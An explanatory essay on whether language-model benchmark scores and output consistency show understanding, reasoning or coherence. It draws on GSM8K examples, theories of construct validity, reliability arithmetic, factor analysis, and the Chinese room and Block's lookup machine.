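# Whether benchmark scores and consistent outputs show understanding, reasoning or coherence in AI models

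## What benchmark scores and consistency measures record

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Many test large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The usual score is accuracy, the share of a model's outputs that match the answers the benchmark counts as correct. Evaluators also measure how consistent a model's outputs are with one another, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

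Benchmark scores and consistency measures both come from counting matches. Papers, AI companies and the press often report them as showing that a model understands arithmetic, reasons or has coherent views. Sceptics do the reverse when they cite a low score or a pair of conflicting answers as proof that a model understands nothing. Both groups make a large inference from a count to a claim about a capacity.

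### One question from GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Human contractors wrote the problems, which each take two to eight steps to solve, and about 1,000 of them serve as the test. In one problem, Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, her French book weighs 4 pounds, her English book weighs 3 pounds, and her history book weighs twice as much as her English book. The task is to find the total weight of the books. The history book weighs 6 pounds, so the total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 17 pounds.

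*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, and looks separately at the claim that people draw from the results. In its GSM8K example, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, where an answer earns a point only if it is the same as the label.

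The label is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, here 17. People write the labels and sometimes make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues had different contractors solve every problem again, then fixed or dropped the problems where the answers differed. In a second check, on a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. A model that matched every label in GSM8K would therefore probably be giving a few wrong answers.

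Exact match also doesn't record how a model reached its answer. Cobbe and colleagues print several wrong answers that their models gave to the problem about Cindy. One model answered 13 because it left out the maths and science books. Another answered 25 because it doubled the combined weight of the French and English books instead of the weight of the English book alone. A third forgot one of the two 2-pound books and answered 15. Some of these mistakes are closer to a solution than others, but all of them score zero. A model can also get full marks by reaching the correct answer, 17, through faulty working, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in practice.

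"The output was 17" and "94% of outputs matched their labels" are records. "The model can solve grade-school word problems" is a broader claim because it covers problems outside the test. "The model is capable of multi-step mathematical reasoning" is broader still, and "the model reasons" isn't limited to mathematics. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they worry about extending the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

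### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and that a procedure called the decoder then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a model that has reached the words "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. A different draw early in the text can lead to a different final answer.

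A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the decoder draws a token. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at the neutral setting of 1, the probabilities become roughly 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the most probable token.

Reruns at temperature 0 can still differ. The setting removes the deliberate randomness "but not quite all of it", as *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, puts it. According to an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), a provider's servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and this slightly changes the arithmetic. Usually this doesn't affect the output. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism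 in LLM Inference* showed experimentally that in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, an early rounding difference can lead to different working and a different result.

A benchmark score from a single run is thus a record of one draw per question.

### What evaluators compare with what

To compute accuracy, an evaluator compares an output with a label. Every other comparison sets outputs beside outputs.

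The simplest consistency measure is rerun consistency, the agreement between a model's answers when it is asked the same question again. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models, acting as evaluators, agree with what they produced as generators. It also checks the rerun consistency of this test on models that include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across 200 items, each run five times, an average of 92.3% of the runs agreed with the most common result for the item.

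An evaluator can also measure paraphrase consistency, which is whether a model's results stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 989 GSM8K problems among other questions. GPT-4.1, now an old OpenAI model, matched the labelled answer on 94.0% of the original wordings and 89.7% on average across all wordings. Although accuracy fell only modestly, the model's results conflicted between wordings on about 15% of the problems. The researchers switched off random sampling, so most of this inconsistency should come from the wording, though a small part may still be variation between reruns. The comparison also depends on the wordings asking the same thing. To check this, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same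 information as the original, and a second program to test whether each wording implied the other. They discarded any paraphrase that failed either check. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and accepted between 92% and 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

An evaluator can also ask different questions whose answers constrain each other. In another GSM8K problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Suppose an evaluator asks what Jeff gets in one conversation and what Brad gets in another. If the model answers 80 and 25, the evaluator can tell without a reference answer that at least one is wrong, because the amounts don't add up to 100. If it answers 75 and 25, the amounts do add up to 100, but both are wrong because 75 is only three times 25. How much such a comparison detects therefore depends on which logical relations the evaluator thought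 to check. Because it tests whether answers with different contents fit together, it is closer than reruns to measuring what people ordinarily mean by coherence among beliefs, preferences or statements.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning.

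A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilogram person steps on it. The scale is perfectly reliable, but 72 is the wrong weight, and more weighings will not reveal the error because it is the same each time. The scale still measures changes in weight correctly: a person whose reading falls from 72 to 69 has lost three kilograms. Validity is therefore a property of the claim that someone bases on a reading, and the same instrument can support one claim well and another badly.

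The scale analogy makes benchmarks seem easier to check than they are. Anyone can test a scale by putting a known ten-kilogram weight on it, but there is no known quantity of reasoning that could be used to test GSM8K in the same way.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from psychological testing to language models. It treats rerunning the same prompt as a test of test-retest reliability, and changing prompt details that shouldn't matter as a test of parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between two versions of a test that should measure the same thing. The comparison is useful, but it makes it easy to confuse a stable score with stable answers.

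If a model has an 80% chance of matching the label on every question, independently on every run, its score on a 1,000-question test will typically land within about 1.3 percentage points of 80%. But about 320 of the answers will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. The score hardly moves because the switches nearly cancel out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on practice questions about a project-management method, found that the standard deviation of scores over five runs was at most 0.583 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores are stable, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The paper also points out that a model can behave consistently and be systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording.

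### Three imaginary models

Cobbe and colleagues print four problems and their labels next to their models' attempts: Cindy's books (17), a week of dog food for a kennel (147), Jeff's share of the dollars (80) and the number of books a man can buy for each of three schools (1800). Suppose an evaluator gives each problem to three models five times. These three models are invented, but every wrong answer below is one that Cobbe and colleagues' models gave to that problem.

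Model A makes the same mistake every time. Model B is usually right, but its answers vary. Model C is right only when the question uses the benchmark's wording, so a second row shows its results on a reworded version. Rerun agreement here means the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer, and five runs of a question make ten pairs.

| Model | Cindy's books (17) | Dog food (147) | Jeff's share (80) | School books (1800) | Accuracy | Rerun agreement |
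|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 49, 49, 49, 49, 49 | 400, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0 of 20 = 0% | 40 of 40 = 100% |
| B | 17, 25, 17, 17, 17 | 147, 147, 56, 147, 147 | 80, 80, 80, 100, 80 | 1800, 1800, 1800, 1800, 18 | 16 of 20 = 80% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| C, benchmark wording | 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 | 147, 147, 147, 147, 147 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 1800, 1800, 1800, 1800, 1800 | 20 of 20 = 100% | 40 of 40 = 100% |
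| C, reworded | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 56, 56, 56, 56, 56 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 162, 162, 162, 162, 162 | 0 of 20 = 0% | 40 of 40 = 100% |

B's figure is 60% because, on each question, four of its five answers agree and one differs. The four matching answers form six of the ten possible pairs.

Rerun agreement and accuracy do not determine each other. A and C both have perfect agreement on the benchmark's wording, but one got every answer wrong and the other got every answer right. If all four of B's errors were on the school-books question and each were 18, its accuracy would still be 16 out of 20, but 36 of the 40 pairs would match, raising agreement from 60% to 90%. Only a perfect score guarantees perfect agreement, because answers that all match one label must also match each other.

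The score also depends on the formula. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measures the share of runs that agree with the most common result. By that measure, B's original answers score 80% instead of 60%.

B happens to answer all four questions correctly in its first run. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported 100% and could not have told B from C. In each of the other four runs, B gets three out of four right and misses a different question each time.

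Neither measure shows a problem with C on the published benchmark. Its failure appears only if someone rewords the questions, and even then its rerun agreement stays at 100%. C is an exaggerated example, but the conflicts that Faghih and colleagues found in GPT-4.1 are a milder version of the same pattern.

The table alone does not establish why each model scored as it did. A may have misunderstood, but its answers would look the same if someone had trained it to fail on purpose. B may understand but slip, or it may follow a rule of thumb that usually works. C may have memorised the test, or it may cope badly with the vocabulary of the new versions. Affirming or denying that a model understands, reasons or is coherent therefore requires further premises, for example that nothing without the ability could have scored so high, or that anything with the ability would have answered both wordings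 alike.

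## Construct validity: from a score to a claim about a capacity

Suppose a model matches 94% of the labels in GSM8K and somebody concludes that it can reason. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model matched 94% of the labels in GSM8K.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the problems that call for reasoning.
3. Nothing other than reasoning is likely to have produced such a score.
4. Models with such scores also do well at other things that reasoning makes possible.
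5. The word "reason" has its ordinary meaning in the conclusion.
6. So the model can reason.

Only line 1 is a record; lines 2 to 5 are premises, and any of them could be false without changing the score. Citing a low score as proof that a model cannot reason requires similar premises: the questions are a fair sample, nothing but a lack of reasoning lowered the score, the model would also struggle with related tasks, and "reason" means the same thing throughout.

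GSM8K contains only arithmetic problems, so it is not a fair sample of reasoning in general, which also includes tasks such as making a legal argument or planning a trip. Psychologists call this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers it a central threat to current benchmarks, because researchers often choose test data for their availability. A benchmark can also be unrepresentative within a narrow subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

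The premise that nothing else produced the score is harder to defend, because the list of possible causes has no end. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Scores dropped significantly on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. Developers can also raise scores without leaked questions, by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that some developers do this to reach high scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. A model can also use a shortcut, a feature of the test set that lets it predict the correct answers without the ability the test is meant to require. Fresh questions rule out memorised answers, but not shortcuts that still work on those questions.

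Low scores can also have causes unrelated to the capacity being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Under exact-match scoring, a model that solves the problem but breaks the format may get the same zero as a model that could not solve it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

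The prediction premise is the easiest to check. Freiesleben gives the example of a company that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. Before relying on the score, the company should check whether models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better. If they don't, the score may still accurately describe how the model did on the test, but it is no use for that decision.

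### Programs named UNDERSTAND

The premise about the word's meaning fails when a researcher defines "reasoning" as success on a certain set of problems and readers take the word in its everyday sense. The researcher's claim may be true by definition, but readers end up believing a much broader one.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a version of this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He criticized AI researchers for naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they hoped those parts had, and he called such names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, in his words, "merely begging the question", and is also the person most likely to be misled. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

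Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this passage and extends its point from programs to benchmarks. Researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension or general language understanding. When models beat the human scores, which typically came from paid online workers, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell thinks the tests' names made it hard for readers to conclude anything else.

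One defence is that the names are only shorthand, which engineers know not to take literally. Mitchell replies that the shorthand misleads the public and the press, and that it can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. She adds that the AI systems of 2021 were still far from the general abilities in the benchmarks' names. Models have improved greatly since then, but her point about the names doesn't depend on that judgement.

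McDermott's test can be applied to GSM8K by renaming the benchmark G0034. The headline result then becomes "the model matched 94% of the labels in G0034". Anyone who concludes from this that the model reasons has to say what the questions are like, what else could explain the score and what the score predicts. But the renaming isn't evidence that the model doesn't reason. A program called UNDERSTAND might understand something even if its author hasn't yet shown that it does.

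### How often researchers defend the inference

Bean and colleagues examined how well articles that introduce benchmarks support their claims. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. A group of 29 experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each article had one expert coder, who answered a fixed list of questions about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and about the article's claims.

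Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Including the articles that gave no definition, about 59% lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. A contested definition isn't a fault in itself, since "reasoning" may have no uncontested definition, and a paper can still state which one it uses.

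Evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles. This count is generous because it includes articles that suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones, so it is not the share of benchmarks shown to be valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the rest, readers cannot tell from the article's analysis whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

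Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly chosen articles. Their average agreement across 30 questions was a modest 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected from answering at random and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Figures that rest on a judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, could therefore shift noticeably with different reviewers. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, because a reader can usually see whether an article reports error bars. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of the six conferences.

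### Three accounts of validity

Bean and colleagues could count the articles that offer evidence of validity without settling what validity is. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about that for seventy years, and their main accounts of validity imply that a benchmark's author should look for different evidence.

The term "construct validity" goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which grew out of an American Psychological Association committee's attempt to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. The familiar method was to compare the test with a criterion. To predict job performance, for example, a psychologist would test applicants, measure their performance independently and compute the correlation. But for anxiety or intelligence, there is no independent measure that everyone accepts as the criterion.

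Cronbach and Meehl's solution was the nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* explains that "nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful". The network is a set of lawful relations that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Suppose a theory holds that anxiety rises before exams, falls after relaxation training and is unrelated to height. If a questionnaire's scores follow all three patterns, that is some evidence that it measures anxiety. If the scores rise with height, something is wrong with the questionnaire or the theory.

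Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane moved the question of validity from the test to how people use its scores. In their view, researchers validate an interpretation by stating the assumptions that link the score to the conclusion and giving evidence for each. The numbered argument about GSM8K follows this approach, as does the point that a faulty bathroom scale can still support a claim about weight loss. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of validity. Critics object that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say when anyone has established it.

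Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Validity is then a property of the test itself. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high has a fault, but it is still valid in this sense because weight exists and heavier people make the reading go up.

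The three accounts differ on an invented case. Suppose larger models score higher on GSM8K only because they have memorised more of it, and that they also happen to be better at logic puzzles and planning. GSM8K scores will then correlate with scores on those other tasks, as a researcher with a theory of reasoning would expect, and under a simple network this would count in the benchmark's favour. Borsboom and colleagues would call the benchmark invalid as a measure of reasoning, because memorised answers caused the differences in scores. Messick and Kane would ask what somebody wanted to conclude from the scores. A high score supports the prediction that a model will probably do well at logic puzzles, but not the claim that it reasoned its way through GSM8K.

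### Freiesleben's network for reasoning

Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He objects that Messick and Kane tell researchers how to defend conclusions from a score but offer little help in working out what "reasoning" or "morality" is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network, a set of laws linking constructs to one another and to observations.

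Freiesleben argues against Borsboom that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three responses. Researchers could look for the attribute inside the model, but he finds that such work has mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as addition. They could stop ascribing capabilities to models, which he thinks is too restrictive because such language helps people describe and predict what models do. Or they could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. Behaviour on one test doesn't cause behaviour on another, so this last option gives up the causal claim and closely resembles a network.

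His worked example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted theory that arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning and working memory. The top level is a general factor that explains why these capabilities tend to rise and fall together. A researcher using this theory to build a reasoning benchmark would follow four steps.

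The researcher starts with the network by writing down which tasks make up reasoning, how much weight each carries, and how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In Freiesleben's simplified version, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

The next step is to build a benchmark for each task. An item for sequence continuation might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct answer. The items have to represent the task and be independent of the models' training data. Two separately built benchmarks for sequence continuation should produce strongly correlated scores. If people intend to use the scores as a stand-in for a practical skill, the scores should also predict that skill.

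The researcher then combines the task scores into a weighted average called the reasoning score, computes it for many models and checks the correlations. The network links reasoning to working memory but not to emotional intelligence, so a correlation with working memory is convergent evidence, and the absence of a correlation with emotional intelligence is discriminant evidence. If reasoning scores correlated equally with everything, the researcher would have no grounds for calling them reasoning scores in particular.

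The last step is to deal with conflicts, and Freiesleben admits that there is no straightforward procedure for this. He cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The benchmarks may be bad, or the theory may be wrong about language models, or both. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, in which scientists can infer from a failed prediction that at least one of their assumptions is false, but not which one. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since the methods for validating them are new.

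The most serious objection to this approach comes from Borsboom, quoted by Freiesleben, who writes that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Different attributes can produce the same pattern of correlations, as in the case of the memorising models. Freiesleben answers that if a real cause exists, correlations will be among its effects, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. He adds that even if no such cause exists, the fit gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. He also points out that researchers can run hundreds of tests on the same model, which psychologists can rarely do with the same person, and so can build a much richer network.

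The reply is good as far as prediction goes, because adding a measure of memorisation to the network would expose the models that memorise. But people who ask whether a model reasons want more than a necessary condition, and a richer network excludes only the rival explanations that somebody thought to include.

Freiesleben starts from a human theory so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning it has when people talk about each other. He expects that the network for language models may eventually look different, and he accepts that revising the network changes the meaning of the word. A researcher who keeps adjusting the network until the models fit may therefore find excellent correlations but draw a conclusion about something other than what readers call reasoning.

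Psychologists have mostly not done what Freiesleben asks of AI researchers. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and concludes that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### How reliability limits a correlation

Every check in a nomological network is a correlation between two measurements, and noise in either one weakens it. The limit is easy to derive. Treat each observed score as a stable part plus noise, so that X = T + E. The reliability of X is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Let Y be a second measurement of the same kind, for instance a criterion that X should predict. If the noise in X is unrelated to the noise in Y and to both stable parts, it adds nothing to the covariance of X and Y. It still adds to the variance of each,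 which makes the correlation smaller:

correlation of X and Y = correlation of their stable parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two sets of scores, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Because the true correlation cannot be greater than 1, the observed correlation can be at most the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In a small sample, chance can push the observed correlation above this limit.

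Suppose a reasoning benchmark has a reliability of 0.81, and the criterion, an expert's rating of how well each model fills in tax forms, has a reliability of 0.64. Even if the benchmark and the ratings reflected exactly the same ability, their correlation would be limited to about √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.36 could estimate that the stable parts of the scores and ratings correlate at 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.5.

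Reliability in this formula depends on which models the researcher compares. On a 1,000-question test where models match around 80% of the labels, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, a variance of 1.6. If the models' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 ÷ 101.6, or about 0.98. If that standard deviation is only 1 point, the reliability falls to 1 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.38, and the expected correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion is at most 0.62. Many benchmarks are in a similar position. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together.

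Low reliability therefore limits how well a score can predict anything. High reliability raises the limit, but even when both reliabilities are 1 and the limit is 1, the actual correlation can be anything, including zero. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) mentions hair length as an example of a variable that is irrelevant to intelligence. Someone with a tape measure could record hair length with almost perfect reliability, but the measurements would not show how intelligent anyone is.

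### Estimating capabilities from many benchmarks at once

If each benchmark is noisy and has its own peculiarities, a researcher might do better to look for what many of them have in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries this with the results of 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models. The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them.

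The standard tool is a latent factor model, which psychologists developed for human test results. It treats each model's 19 scores as the product of a few hidden capabilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of scores, f is the model's level on each capability, L is how strongly each task depends on each capability, and e is error specific to the task. In a good result, tasks that seem to need the same skill depend on the same hidden capability, and unrelated tasks depend on different ones.

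Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac had earlier tried to sort benchmark results into capabilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the one in Freiesleben's example, but could not get an acceptable fit. They instead found a general factor that influenced every test, which they compared to general intelligence in humans. Kearns suspects that this factor mostly reflects a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in it), because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. People have no equivalent of a parameter count. He concludes that researchers should not apply theories of human cognition wholesale to language models. Ilić and Gignac's failure is limited evidence against Freiesleben's proposal, though, because they sorted existing benchmarks, whereas Freiesleben proposes designing benchmarks to fit the network.

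Kearns made two changes to the standard statistical model. He let an AI model's size influence its hidden capabilities directly. He also replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because multiple-choice scores level off near the guessing rate at the bottom and near 100% at the top.

In the standard version, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He describes the first as relevant to simple counting and parsing, and the second as relevant to tasks that need reasoning steps or a feel for meaning, such as spotting sarcasm. He describes the third as relevant to keeping track of things over several steps. It appears mainly in the largest models.

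Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size, but his own results suggest that switching to the S-shaped curve broke it up. When he used that curve and left size out, the three largest factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Two standard indices that penalise unnecessary complexity favoured including size, while the measures of raw fit were slightly better without it.

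He also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on an omitted task. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how it related to those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. His method did better than a competing method from computer science on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average improvement came from one task, Temporal sequences.

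The method lets researchers check whether a group of benchmarks measures one thing or several, which a single score cannot show. It is less useful for identifying what those things are, because Kearns named the factors by looking at which tasks depended on them, and another reader might name them differently. Borsboom and colleagues also require, for validity, that the capabilities cause the scores, and Kearns states that his model is purely observational and gives no rigorous basis for saying that they do.

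## What understanding could mean when said of a machine

To validate a benchmark as a test of understanding, one must first decide what understanding is, and philosophers have several incompatible answers. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads its answers from a table of observations. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

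Two scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. One thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, so she chooses LOOK-UP. The other thinks performance is only indirect evidence of it, and he chooses EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

### What each account requires

On an ability account, understanding something means being able to do a wide enough range of things with it, such as making predictions, solving problems or using a word properly in different contexts. How the system does them does not matter. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Wittgenstein, who identified a word's meaning with its use, and to behaviourists who took mental states to be tendencies to behave in certain ways. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework along similar lines, which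 researchers can adapt by choosing which questions, answers and explanations count.

Benchmark scores are most directly relevant to this account, but a score reflects only a sample of the ability. LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that isn't in its table, whereas EQUATION can handle any time. A supporter of the ability account can therefore prefer EQUATION too, as long as the ability has to extend to new cases. It is harder to say how far it has to extend. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, it might understand falling objects in general, or only objects falling where there is no air.

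On a model-based account, a system understands a subject only if it has an internal representation of the subject and uses it to produce its answers. The second condition is needed because a system can have a representation without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction. A good score is evidence of such a representation only if a system without one would probably have done worse. The two programs could get identical scores on times that are in LOOK-UP's table, so people who hold this view also want to look inside the system.

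Explanatory accounts start from the difference between knowing why and understanding why. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) retells a standard example in which a child is told that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows why there was a fire, but may not know how faulty wiring starts one. Understanding in this sense requires grasping how facts depend on one another. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, ties it to being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, for example if the power had been off. The child would get full marks on a benchmark that asked only for the cause of the fire, so correct answers to unfamiliar what-if questions would be much better evidence of understanding.

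Explanatory understanding also comes in degrees. In another of Wei's examples, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit understands orbits well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. The same answer can therefore pass or fail depending on the standard, which whoever writes a benchmark has to choose.

Some philosophers add a requirement about the system's history, usually that its words or internal states have the right causal connection to the things they are about. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. The system has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If the system understands the first Alex but not the second, the difference must lie in its history. Its internal state would be the same whichever Alex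 it had met, so no test of its present behaviour could reveal the difference.

Others require consciousness or intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't felt it, though the girl could probably define the word and pass a written test on it. But many philosophers reject this requirement. Henk de Regt's account, for example, doesn't depend on subjective awareness. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues are working on whether a single benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both humans and machines.

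### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would say no, even though the story doesn't state this. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

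John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and identify the symbols only by shape. He does not know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

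In his Chinese room argument, Searle imagines running a program that answers questions in Chinese while he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks, so running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he holds that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too.

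The best answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Searle is only one component of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle responds that he could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

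That last step doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's cells divide, for example, though the person doesn't. The memorised rules might likewise make up a second system that understands Chinese without the English-speaking Searle being aware of it. Searle objects that this Chinese system would know only which squiggle follows which, whereas the English speaker knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He adds that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because of its behaviour, when the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough. He is right about that, but his description of what the Chinese system knows assumes his own conclusion. The thought experiment makes it very plausible that the person following the rules needn't understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether the system as a whole does.

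Searle accepts that it would be rational to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and nobody knew anything more about it. He would withdraw that judgement on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. Everyone knows that a language model runs on a program, so on his view its test answers can be only weak evidence that it understands.

### Block's machine that looks up every reply

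LOOK-UP is a much smaller version of a machine that Block (1981) describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, so his argument is also a problem for ability accounts of understanding.

Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every typed conversation that fits in an hour and in which one side gives only sensible replies. To keep those replies consistent, they might write the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It could continue like this for the whole hour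 and pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages.

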